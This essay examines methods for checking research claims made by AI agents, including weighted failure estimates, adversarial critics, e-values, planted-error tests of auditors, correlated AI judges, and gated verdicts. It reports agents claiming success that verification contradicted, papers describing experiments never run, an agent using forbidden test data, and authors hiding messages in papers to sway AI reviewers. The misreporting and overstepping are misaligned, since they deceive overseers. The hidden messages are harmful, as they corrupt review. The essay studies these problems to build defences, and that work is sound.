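An adversarial search concentrates tests on conditions where failure is likely, so the share of tests that fail does not estimate the system's overall failure rate. The search may also miss some possible failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that such searches tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one.

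In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) show how to search for failures and still estimate the failure rate. They tested software that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft, using a simulator to vary the angle of approach and the distance. After each round, they fitted a statistical model to the results and chose new tests where the model was uncertain, near the boundary of the predicted failure region, and inside that region.

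To turn such results into a rate, the evaluator weights each test by how common its conditions are in real use, p(x), divided by how often the search chose them, q(x):

failure rate = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a search tries a method on 80 noisy datasets and 20 clean ones, and the method fails on 40 of the noisy ones. If only 2% of datasets in real use are noisy, each noisy test has a weight of 0.02/0.8 = 0.025 and each clean test a weight of 0.98/0.2 = 4.9. The estimated failure rate is

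(40 × 0.025) / (80 × 0.025 + 20 × 4.9) = 1%,

although 40% of the tests failed. Even the 1% is shaky, because 20 clean datasets without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on clean data. The search spent too few tests on ordinary conditions to settle the matter.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows how likely the search was to choose each test. Those probabilities are unknown when a language model searches for failures by its own judgement, so the evaluator needs a separate random sample from the intended use to estimate the failure rate.

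### Writing the boundary into the claim

A claim with its boundary should give the range tested, the size of the effect across that range, and the region where the answer is unknown. If the bisection turned out as planned, "the method improves accuracy" would become:

> On this dataset and model, the method raises average accuracy by about 1.0 point with 10,000 training examples and 0.25 points with 80,000. With 160,000 examples, any gain is probably below 0.2 points. There are no results for other datasets or models.

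Before adding an exclusion, the evaluator should check that the test was sound. He et al. treat a failure in an agent's new experiment as feedback instead of a refutation, because the agent may have swapped the metric or skipped a control.

Exclusions can also hide how weak a claim is. If a method helps on seven of ten datasets, an agent could limit the claim to those seven and make it fit the results perfectly. A boundary is more useful as a rule that could be wrong, such as that the method fails when more than 10% of the labels are incorrect. The evaluator can then test the rule by using it to predict the outcome on new datasets and running the method on them.

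## Have critics try to refute the claim

An evaluator can only test the boundaries and alternatives they think of. A critic may think of bugs, conditions and rival explanations that both the agent and the evaluator missed. The critic also has to turn each doubt into a test, whereas an ordinary reviewer can stop after voicing it.

### From an objection to a test

The procedure has five steps:

1. The evaluator gives the critic the paper and read-only copies of the code, data and run record.
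2. Before running anything, the critic lists other explanations for the result.
3. For each explanation, the critic proposes a test and writes down what to expect if the explanation is right and what to expect if the agent is right. If the two predictions are the same, the test is useless.
4. The critic runs the test with fresh seeds or data.
5. The evaluator records whether the claim survived, failed or remains in doubt, and lists any objections that nobody tested.

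Suppose the new learning-rate schedule lowered the loss by 1.3% in the planned 24 pairs of runs. A critic might propose these tests:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result if the critic is right |
|---|---|---|
| The new schedule ends at a lower learning rate, which reduces the loss by itself | Give the old schedule the same final rate | The old schedule catches up |
| Another job slowed the graphics card during some runs of the old schedule, so they completed fewer steps in five minutes | Repeat the affected pairs on an idle card | The gain shrinks in those pairs |
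| The scoring program skips long documents, on which the new schedule does worse | Score every document | The gain shrinks or disappears |

The critic would need the run record to notice the slow runs and the code to notice the skipped documents. The tests also bear on different claims. If the old schedule does as well once it has the same final rate, the agent is wrong that steadier early training caused the gain, but the agent's schedule still beats the old one as originally run. If the gain disappears when every document is counted, the agent's schedule is not an improvement.

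Critics can also be wrong by chance. If a claim is true and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of contradicting it, at least one will do so 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). The evaluator should therefore repeat any test that seems to refute the claim.

### The falsification-first standard

Fa and Culjak, whose two agents drew opposite conclusions about vitamin D from the same survey, want to make this kind of attack a condition of publication. They note that a coding agent can run its program after every change and rule out versions that fail. An agent analysing a fixed dataset has no such test. It can keep changing variables and models, but this usually adds plausible explanations instead of eliminating them. Only new experiments can do that, so Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's conclusions in the empirical sciences as hypotheses until someone tests them experimentally.

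One proposal for studies without experiments is a falsification-first standard. A result is incomplete until it comes with the best attempt to refute it, aimed at problems such as confounding, biased selection, measurement error and arbitrary analytic choices. Journals would require a package that reviewers can run, and would encourage reviewers to have an agent attack the main claim.

Their main argument is that researchers now have less excuse for skipping such checks. Each check used to take time that could have gone into the next paper, but an agent that can produce an analysis with very little time or effort can also try to refute it with very little.

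This is convincing as far as computing is concerned, but someone still has to decide which objections are serious and whether the tests are fair. Fa and Culjak suggest that the agent that wrote the analysis can also critique it. But that agent could choose tests that its claim is sure to pass, so a separate critic is safer.

### POPPER and e-values

Fa and Culjak point to POPPER as evidence that automated falsification is feasible. Kexin Huang and colleagues presented this system in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025). Its agents take a hypothesis, such as the claim that a gene regulates a certain process, and design a series of tests that could prove it wrong. POPPER then combines the results using e-values, a measure of evidence that lets the agent decide after each test whether to run another.

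An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no effect, so a large e-value is evidence of an effect. If there is no effect, the e-value has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, because a probability q of reaching 20 contributes at least 20q to the average, which cannot exceed 1.

E-values from independent tests can be multiplied, because the average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages, which is again at most 1. One common way to convert a p-value into an e-value is

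e = 1/(2√p).

Three tests might then give:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0156 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 3 | 24 |

The product is 24, which is above 20, so the hypothesis passes at a 5% error rate. None of the three tests would have been enough alone, because a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20.

Multiplying the p-values themselves would overstate the evidence. Three p-values of 0.2 have a product of 0.008, but three independent tests of a nonexistent effect give a product that small 14% of the time.

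The agent can stop as soon as the product reaches 20 and still have an error rate of at most 5%. Similarly, someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however they decide when to quit. But the agent must count every test it runs. If it had also run a test with an e-value of 0.6 before the third test, the product would be 14.4, and leaving that test out would break the 5% guarantee.

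The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent, or at least each to remain valid given the earlier results, which is hard to ensure when several tests use the same data. Each test must also bear on the hypothesis, because an e-value limits errors due to chance but cannot correct a poor choice of test. Fa and Culjak mention a false positive from POPPER's own case studies, in which a genetic variant was associated with a gene's activity in one type of white blood cell, and the agent took this as evidence of regulation that did not exist.

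This conversion also gives little weight to contrary evidence. Even a p-value of 1 produces an e-value of 0.5, so a complete failure would only halve the product, from 24 to 12. If a critic finds a decisive counterexample, the evaluator should treat it as a refutation instead of combining it with earlier successes.

According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as doctoral-level bioinformaticians, in a fraction of the time. But it has worked only with existing databases, so it cannot yet supply the new experiments that Fa and Culjak consider essential.

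### What critics miss without the files

Luo and colleagues also ran their leakage audit on three other faults, with and without the code and logs, using 200 projects per fault. The auditor's instructions named the fault to look for.

| Fault | Paper alone: faults found / false alarms | Paper, logs and code: faults found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
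| Data leakage | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
| Selection by test scores | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |
| All four | 47% / 44% | 78% / 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did barely better than chance. Adding the files helped with every fault, but the auditor still raised false alarms on 42% of the projects with suitable datasets, perhaps because suitability is partly a matter of judgement. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old and fairly small model, so current critics should do better. But their job would be harder in practice, because nobody would tell them which fault to look for.

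*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of review on papers that agents had written from start to finish. Its system, ResearchArena, gave three coding agents short guidelines and had each agent make three attempts in each of 13 fields of computer science, which produced 117 papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, scored each paper from 0 to 10 based on the manuscript alone. The three agents then reviewed all the papers on the same scale, with read-only access to the code and results.

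| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Score with access to the files | Papers that contradicted their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

Judged by the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as human submissions to the ICLR conference, which averaged 5.59 for accepted papers and 5.34 for rejected ones. With the files available, Claude Code's lead over Codex almost vanished. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also inspected every paper and its files themselves, and the last column shows their results. They concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

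The drop in scores can't be attributed to the files alone, because the reviewers changed too. Luo and colleagues kept the same auditor and changed only what it could see, so their comparison is better evidence of what the files contribute. ResearchArena does show that the manuscript-only scores are weak evidence of quality. Human reviewers had scored the accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points above the rejected ones, but the Stanford reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher, and its comments favoured acceptance for 52% of the rejected papers.

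Some bias remained even when AI reviewers had access to the files. Both kinds of AI review credited papers for honesty about negative results, which human reviewers would not have counted as a strength.

### Planting errors to measure a critic

A critic's report is hard to interpret unless evaluators know how often the critic misses real errors and how often it objects to sound work. They can measure both by planting errors in some research packages and mixing them with clean ones. The miss rate is the share of planted errors that the critic does not report, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean packages in which it reports an error.

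Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors to test audits of their own research agent, which saves a checkpoint after every step. They took 50 claims from its study of variable stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims, and did the same for two other agents that had worked on the same problem.

An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's claims when it could search the run record, and 0.268 when it could not. For the other two agents, it scored 0.135 and 0.315 without their records. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so without the records the auditor must have left most of the altered claims unflagged rather than guessing freely.

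F1 has a drawback here because it merges misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

With 25 planted errors, an auditor that misses two and raises no false alarms has an F1 score of 46/48, or 0.96. An auditor that finds every error but also flags two sound claims scores 50/52, also 0.96. Misses would matter more to someone deciding whether to rely on a published result, and false alarms would matter more to someone who has to check every objection, so an evaluator should report the two rates separately.

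The errors that auditors missed were often hard to find in the record. One altered report gave the share of stars with measurements in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file that held the true value. In another report, Queen and colleagues had deleted a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data, and all three auditors missed the deletion. Similarly, AI judges in the study contract experiment caught contradictions but rarely noticed missing items, so a test set should include errors of omission.

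All of these planted errors conflict with something in the record. But *Beyond the Text* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' papers against their code, warns that a consistent package may still rest on flawed assumptions or a badly designed experiment. A fair test of a critic therefore also needs some design errors, such as an untuned baseline that the paper and the code both describe correctly.

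Queen and colleagues also ran a study in which eight people had an hour to find errors in a paper about protein mutations. The researchers had planted some of the errors. All eight participants had the paper and code, and four also had the agent's checkpoints and an AI assistant that could search them.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, checkpoints and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
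| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but the group without the assistant also lacked the checkpoints, so the study cannot separate the assistant's effect from that of the checkpoints. Four people per group is also very few. The other 19 reports from the assisted group are not necessarily false alarms, since the paper could have contained errors that nobody planted. The 51 problems that MechEvalAgent reported and the experts had not listed may also be real. Someone who knows the field has to check such reports before counting them against the critic.

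The assistant found one serious error that nobody had planted. It traced some of the agent's predictions back to a download of test data that the agent had been told to avoid. The team restored the checkpoint from before the download, blocked the source and continued the project.

With both error rates, an evaluator can work out how much a verdict should change their mind. Suppose 30% of projects contain a fault of the kinds that Luo and colleagues studied. With the full record, their auditor found 78.3% of the faults and raised false alarms on 30% of clean projects. After a flag, the chance of a fault is

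(0.3 × 0.783) / (0.3 × 0.783 + 0.7 × 0.30) = 53%,

and if there is no flag it falls to 12%. With the paper alone, the same calculation gives 31% after a flag and 29% without one. A review of that quality adds almost nothing to what the evaluator already knew.

Small test sets leave these rates uncertain. If a critic misses six of 30 planted errors, its true miss rate could be from about 10% to 37%. The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones, so someone other than the critic's developer should choose which errors to plant.

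### Shadow evaluations

People who have just spent months on a question may be the best-informed critics of another study of it, because they know its difficulties at first hand. Kirgis and colleagues recruited such critics for their shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, so it could not find the answers online. They then asked each paper's authors to grade the agent's work like any other submission.

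One question was how to detect inputs unlike those a tabular prediction model was built for. The agent working on it was the one that concluded too much from six failed signals. The other question was how the personas, or characters, that language models adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing. The researchers who wrote the questions gave no hints about promising approaches.

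The personas paper received 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the tabular paper 1 out of 6, a strong rejection. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first ideas similar to their own, but they objected to the work that followed. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Before the runs, twelve collaborators had given a median estimate of a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

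The agents had plenty of criticism to work with. They could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, and to three outside AI review tools. The internal reviewer never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the same faults as the human graders:

| Human grader's criticism | The agent's own final review |
|---|---|
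| The personality traits appear hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| The measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the style |
| A few failed signals do not show that no signal works | Six failed statistics do not establish that there is no advantage |
| The paper makes no original positive contribution | The result largely confirms what people already believed |

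The agents mostly responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications until the papers described their weaknesses accurately. They did not replace the weak data or start again with a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues think this was partly because the AI reviews listed fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them as similarly important. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

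Neither agent was limited by time or money. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent abandoned all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then put its paper through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a weak rejection. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

Criticism helped when an agent turned it into an experiment. After a poor first review, the agent working on personas ran the stronger tests the reviewer asked for. One of them gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. An evaluator should therefore record what test each objection led to, since adding a caveat to the discussion section does not settle whether the objection was right.

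The evidence is limited. There were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The team repeated the tabular project with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which have since been superseded. The project's leaders acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and that they would like people who disagree with them on the core team of future evaluations.

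The study also cannot show how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Giving the same reviewers the original authors' papers would have been a partial control.

### Nine hundred agent-written papers

A much larger experiment, judged by AI, had a more favourable result. From August 19 to November 12, 2026, agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers on alphaXiv, a site for discussing research. People chose the broad themes and budgets, while the agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and criticized each other's work in 229 chat rooms.

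Two AI judges then compared 202 of the papers with similar human preprints, without knowing which were which. The Russian technology site iXBT gives their average scores out of 10 in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026):

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
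| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The lead in rigour conflicts with the verdicts of the human graders in the shadow evaluations and ResearchArena. The agents here may have been better, since the experiment is more recent and they could correct each other's mistakes. Times Higher Education reports that they often retracted mistaken claims in public before publication. But the judges' scores are weak evidence of rigour if they are based on the text, as the ratings for novelty and significance were. A carefully qualified paper can get a high score for rigour even if its code has a bug.

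The experiment partly supports this doubt. In its final week, one laboratory started a journal whose AI reviewers ran the code, and they caught flaws that text-only AI reviews had missed. According to Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, checking important criticisms against the code and data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. It is unclear from the report whether these were the papers' conclusions or the reviewers'. Either way, reading alone had led to the wrong answer in about half the cases.

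The gap in originality is wider than the novelty scores suggest. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to choose small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. A critic who checks only whether a claim is true would pass many such papers, so someone also has to judge whether the claim matters.

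### Critics that share the author's blind spots

Many systems use the same language model as author and critic. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to human work that was better. The tasks came from Epoch's own research, so the finding is relevant to agents that review papers or choose between drafts.

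A common precaution is to give the critic a fresh context, so that it does not see the reasoning behind the author's conclusion. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics laboratory that assigns proposing and evaluating claims to separate agents to reduce self-confirmation. A fresh context should help when the author's own reasoning led it to a mistake, but it cannot give the critic knowledge that the underlying model lacks. He et al. used AI reviewers with fresh contexts to check the tests that their tool generated from written claims, and say that their results do not show whether those tests would pass independent human review.

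The cost of shared blind spots is easy to calculate. If two critics each miss a share m of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two critics each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both would miss 4% of errors. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 12%, and at a correlation of 1 the second critic would catch nothing the first missed. The evaluator can estimate the correlation by giving both critics the same planted errors and counting how often they miss the same ones.

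Using a model from another company may lower the correlation between models' errors, but models that learned from similar text can still share mistaken assumptions. A human expert in the field is a better safeguard against those assumptions, especially if they can check data the agent never used, such as the published crystal structure in the search for methane-storing materials.

Authors can also try to influence a critic directly. Luo and colleagues cite a report of researchers hiding messages in their papers to get better reviews from AI systems, a trick that has worked quite well. The evaluator should therefore remove hidden text first and instruct the critic to treat everything in the author's files as evidence, not instructions. Planting such a message in a few test packages would show whether the critic follows it.

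## Combine the evidence into a verdict

By this stage an evaluator may have seven results that support different conclusions. This invented case shows how to combine them into a verdict. An agent tries 40 recipes for training a classifier on 10,000 examples and keeps the one with the best score. On 2,000 test items, the old recipe gets 81.0% right and the new one 84.0%, so the agent claims a gain of 3 percentage points.

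The evaluator finds 120 test items that also appear in the training data. The old recipe got 90 of these right and the new one 118. Without them, the gain is

(1,680 − 118)/1,880 − (1,620 − 90)/1,880 = 1.7 points.

The duplicates supplied 28 of the 60 extra correct answers behind the agent's claim. The full set of results is:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Removing duplicates cuts the gain from 3.0 to 1.7 points |
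| Reproduction | A rerun of the agent's code gives the reported scores |
| Resampling | Five fresh seeds, scored on new items, give gains of 1.9, 0.4, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.8 |
| Ablation | The gain comes from the new training schedule |
| Sensitivity analysis | The gain is positive in 21 of 24 specifications |
| Failure boundary | The gain is gone at 160,000 training examples |
| Critique | The new schedule trains for longer, and at equal steps 0.8 points remain |

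### The flaw in a weighted average

An evaluator could score the original 3-point claim from 0 to 1 on each check and take the average. The claim might get 0 for leakage, 1.0 for reproduction, 0.9 for resampling because every seed shows a gain, 0.9 for ablation, 0.8 for critique and 0.9 for sensitivity analysis. The failure boundary lies outside the claim's scope and gets no score. The average is

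(0 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9)/6 = 0.75.

With a pass mark of 0.7, the claim passes, although almost half of the gain came from leaked answers.

Giving leakage more weight solves the problem only for leakage. The other five scores average 0.9, so if leakage has a weight of w, the total is 0.9(1 − w), which falls below the pass mark of 0.7 once w exceeds 22%. But a failed reproduction or a critic's refutation should also be enough to reject a claim, and the six checks can't all have weights that large because the weights must add up to 100%. Raising the pass mark to 0.8 would reject this claim, but it would also reject one that scored 0.78 on every check.

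AI reviewers can make the same mistake without calculating an average. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run. Some AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some reviewers flagged an integrity problem in a paper and still scored it high enough for acceptance.

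Medical researchers have long faced this problem. Cochrane's *Summary assessments of the risk of bias* discourages reviewers of clinical trials from adding up item scores. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), warns about measures that combine several outcomes, such as heart attack, stroke and death. A drug can improve the combined measure by improving the least important outcome while worsening a more important one, so the guidance also asks for the result for each outcome.

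### What gates cost

A gate avoids this flaw because good results elsewhere cannot offset a failure. Ding and colleagues describe a test in which a research agent controlled only by its instructions claimed success on all eight tasks, although none of the results passed verification. The agent's claims matched the verified results only when the system itself enforced the gates.

Cochrane's current tool for randomized trials, described in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), works in a similar way. Reviewers rate five sources of bias as low risk, some concerns or high risk, and the trial as a whole gets the worst of the five ratings. Reviewers can override the overall rating if they give a written reason. Several ratings of "some concerns" can also make the overall rating high risk.

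The drawback is that gates reject sound work too. If six gates each pass 95% of true claims and their results are independent, the share of true claims that passes all six is

0.95⁶ = 74%.

The share of claims that pass every gate could be as high as 95% if the same claims fail every gate, or as low as 70% if no claim fails more than one.

The same loss occurs in drug trials. In an FDA example, a drug must work on two independent measures, and a trial with an 80% chance of success on each has only a 64% chance on both. The agency recommends a larger trial, with about a 90% chance of success on each measure, and does not accept a looser significance level to compensate. It also advises careful thought before requiring success on more than two measures.

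In the invented case, the evaluator could most easily miss a true claim by running too few seeds. Suppose the plan required the lower end of the 95% interval to be at least 0.3 points, the smallest useful gain. If the true gain is 1.1 points and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.6, the claim will pass this gate only about 60% of the time with five seeds, but about 96% of the time with ten.

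### When checks share a blind spot

Several gates seem to offer strong protection against false claims. If six checks each miss 30% of false claims, and their misses are independent, all six miss only

0.3⁶ = 0.07%.

But if all six miss the same claims, 30% still get through. Most real sets of checks will be somewhere in between. Let b be the share of false claims with a fault that none of the checks can detect, and suppose the remaining misses are independent. The share that passes all six is then

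b + (1 − b) × ((0.3 − b)/(1 − b))⁶.

| False claims that no check can catch (b) | False claims that pass all six checks | Chance that a claim that passes is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 94% |
| 15% | 15.0% | 83% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 71% |

The last column assumes that half of all claims are true and that 74% of the true ones pass. Even a small blind spot accounts for nearly all the false claims that get through. A single check would give a 76% chance that a passing claim is true. The six checks in the bottom row do worse because they reject more true claims without catching any more false ones.

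The duplicates in the invented case are a blind spot of this kind. A rerun, an ablation and a sensitivity analysis on the original 2,000 items would all have included them. To find such weaknesses, the evaluator can list what the checks have in common:

| Shared ingredient | Checks that may depend on it | How to break the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Reproduction, ablation, sensitivity analysis | Score the final recipes on newly collected items |
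| Training and scoring code | Every check that runs the agent's code | Have someone rebuild the method from its description |
| Language model | Critique, choice of specifications, review of the code | Add a human expert or a very different model |

Several studies have measured dependence between AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

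n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges. Cleverer ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap.

Better models do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

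The evidence on using models from different companies is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found a lower correlation between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), but 21 combinations of model and prompt were still worth only 2.6 independent votes.

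When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone reached 93.3%, so an evaluator should not add weak judges just for variety. These figures come from short judging tasks, and the correlations between reviews of whole research projects could be higher or lower.

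### A few gates and a full profile

The evaluator can also report every result separately, without a total. *Open-Endedness Bench*, for instance, never merges its scores for different aspects of an agent's work. This preserves the most information, but a reader who has to make a decision must still combine the results, and may look only at the headline gain.

| Rule | Effect on the leaked 3-point claim | Main weakness | Best use |
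|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Passes with 0.75 | Hides a fatal fault | Choosing which of many results to examine first |
| Gates | Stops until the agent corrects it | Rejects some true claims | Faults that would make the claim false |
| Profile | Shows the leak beside the good results | Leaves the decision to the reader | Setting the scope and wording of a claim |

The best approach is to use a few conditions as gates and report the remaining evidence as a profile. In the invented case, four conditions should be gates: no uncorrected leakage, a successful reproduction, a large enough gain with fresh seeds, and no confirmed refutation by a critic. If each gate independently passes 95% of true claims, 81% of true claims pass all four. Ablation, sensitivity analysis and the failure boundary then determine what the claim may include.

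An agent can correct a claim that fails a gate and resubmit it. The claim of a 3-point gain fails because of the duplicates, but the agent can still claim a gain on clean data, as long as the new claim goes through the remaining gates.

### Which checks to run first

If a claim must pass every gate, the evaluator can stop at the first failure that cannot be corrected. The cheapest order depends on the cost c of each check and the probability q that it ends the inquiry. Running check 1 before check 2 costs c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ on average, while the reverse order costs c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁. The first order is cheaper if

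c₁/q₁ < c₂/q₂.

The evaluator should therefore start with the lowest ratio of cost to probability. Several researchers found this rule independently in the 1960s, according to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021). With invented figures for the case, it gives:

| Gate | Computing time (hours) | Chance of ending the inquiry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for leakage | 1 | 25% | 4 |
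| Rerun | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| Five fresh seeds for each recipe | 5 | 40% | 12.5 |
| Critic's tests | 8 | 25% | 32 |

In this order, the gates take an average of 8.4 hours per claim, compared with 12.6 in the reverse order and 15 if the evaluator always runs all four. Leaving the profile until last saves more time. If the ablation, the specifications and the boundary search take another 60 hours, the evaluator will spend that time on only 30% of claims.

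The rule assumes that the results are independent. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reports that finding the best order is NP-complete if they are not, so no fast method is known for every case. With four gates, the evaluator can compare all 24 orders, but estimating the dependence is harder. The leakage search should come first anyway, because a leak found later would force the evaluator to repeat every check that used the same items.

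Stopping early also limits what a laboratory can learn about the agent. If the laboratory stops after finding duplicates, it won't discover that the same agent ignores training time. It should run the complete set of checks on at least a random sample of failed claims.

### How to treat inconclusive results

In the invented case, a gain of 0.8 points remains in the critic's test, where both recipes train for the same number of steps. If this average also comes from five seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6, its 95% interval is about 0.1 to 1.5. There is probably some gain, but it could be smaller than the useful minimum of 0.3. The verdict is therefore inconclusive on the claim that the schedule is useful even without longer training.

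An inconclusive result should not pass a gate, but it is also not evidence that the claim is false. The Discovery Certification Protocol from Ning and colleagues labels incomplete audits and statistical uncertainty separately because the first requires finishing or repairing the audit and the second requires more data. Here, if the true gain is 0.8 points, about 14 fresh seeds would give an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.3.

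The plan should limit the number of extra attempts. Each attempt has up to a 2.5% chance of passing a gain that is too small, so an evaluator who repeats the test until it passes, up to ten times, could have a 22% chance of accepting such a gain. A safe rule is to allow one extension of a fixed size and judge the claim on the new seeds alone.

Missing information needs a different rule. For Higgins and colleagues, its meaning depends on the question. When the question is whether there are signs of a problem, missing information means only that there is no evidence of one. When the question is about something researchers are expected to report, such as how many participants dropped out, its absence is a reason for concern. Similarly, a critic who finds no sign of cheating has not found a fault, but an agent that leaves failed runs out of its record gives the evaluator a reason to doubt the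 claim.

Averaging works particularly badly when results are missing. If the agent withholds its training data and the evaluator drops the leakage score, the average rises from 0.75 across all six scores to 0.90 across the other five.

### The claim that survives

The rerun passes, and the search for duplicates corrects the gain to 1.7 points. The five fresh seeds have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the interval is

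1.1 ± 2.78 × 0.6/√5, or 0.4 to 1.8.

The interval's lower end is above 0.3, so the recipe passes. A fall from 1.7 to 1.1 is unsurprising after picking the best of 40 recipes, but the interval includes 1.7, so five seeds are too few to confirm that luck inflated the earlier figure.

The recipe still works as submitted, so the critic's objection doesn't refute the gain, but it does weaken the agent's explanation. The ablation shows that the schedule matters, but the schedule changes both the learning rate and the length of training. The difference between 1.1 and 0.8 is also small compared with the noise, so nobody can tell how much the extra training contributes.

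Suppose that the three specifications without a gain all use a metric that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The 21 others do not make the claim 88% likely to be true, but the pattern shows that the agent should limit its claim to overall accuracy. The boundary search supplies the last restriction. Together, the results support this claim:

> On this task, with this model and 10,000 training examples, the new recipe raises overall accuracy by about 1.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.8). The gain comes from the new training schedule, and longer training may account for part of it. The gain disappears at 160,000 examples. There are no results for other models or tasks.

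The claim does not attribute the recipe to the agent's experiments, because nobody tested whether another agent could have found it without them. It also does not include an estimate of how often the agent would succeed on a new problem, since there was only one run.

### Whether the checks are worth their cost

At half an hour per training run, the agent's search took 20 hours. The gates and the profile take 75 hours, and settling the equal-steps question would take another 14. Applying the whole standard to every result would take far more computing time than the agent's research.

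Human time is harder to find. Kirgis and colleagues point out that even well-matched conference reviewers are not expected to check technical details, and that NeurIPS asks them to examine the core arguments without verifying every line. Automated checks can do some of this work, but a person must still judge the refutations.

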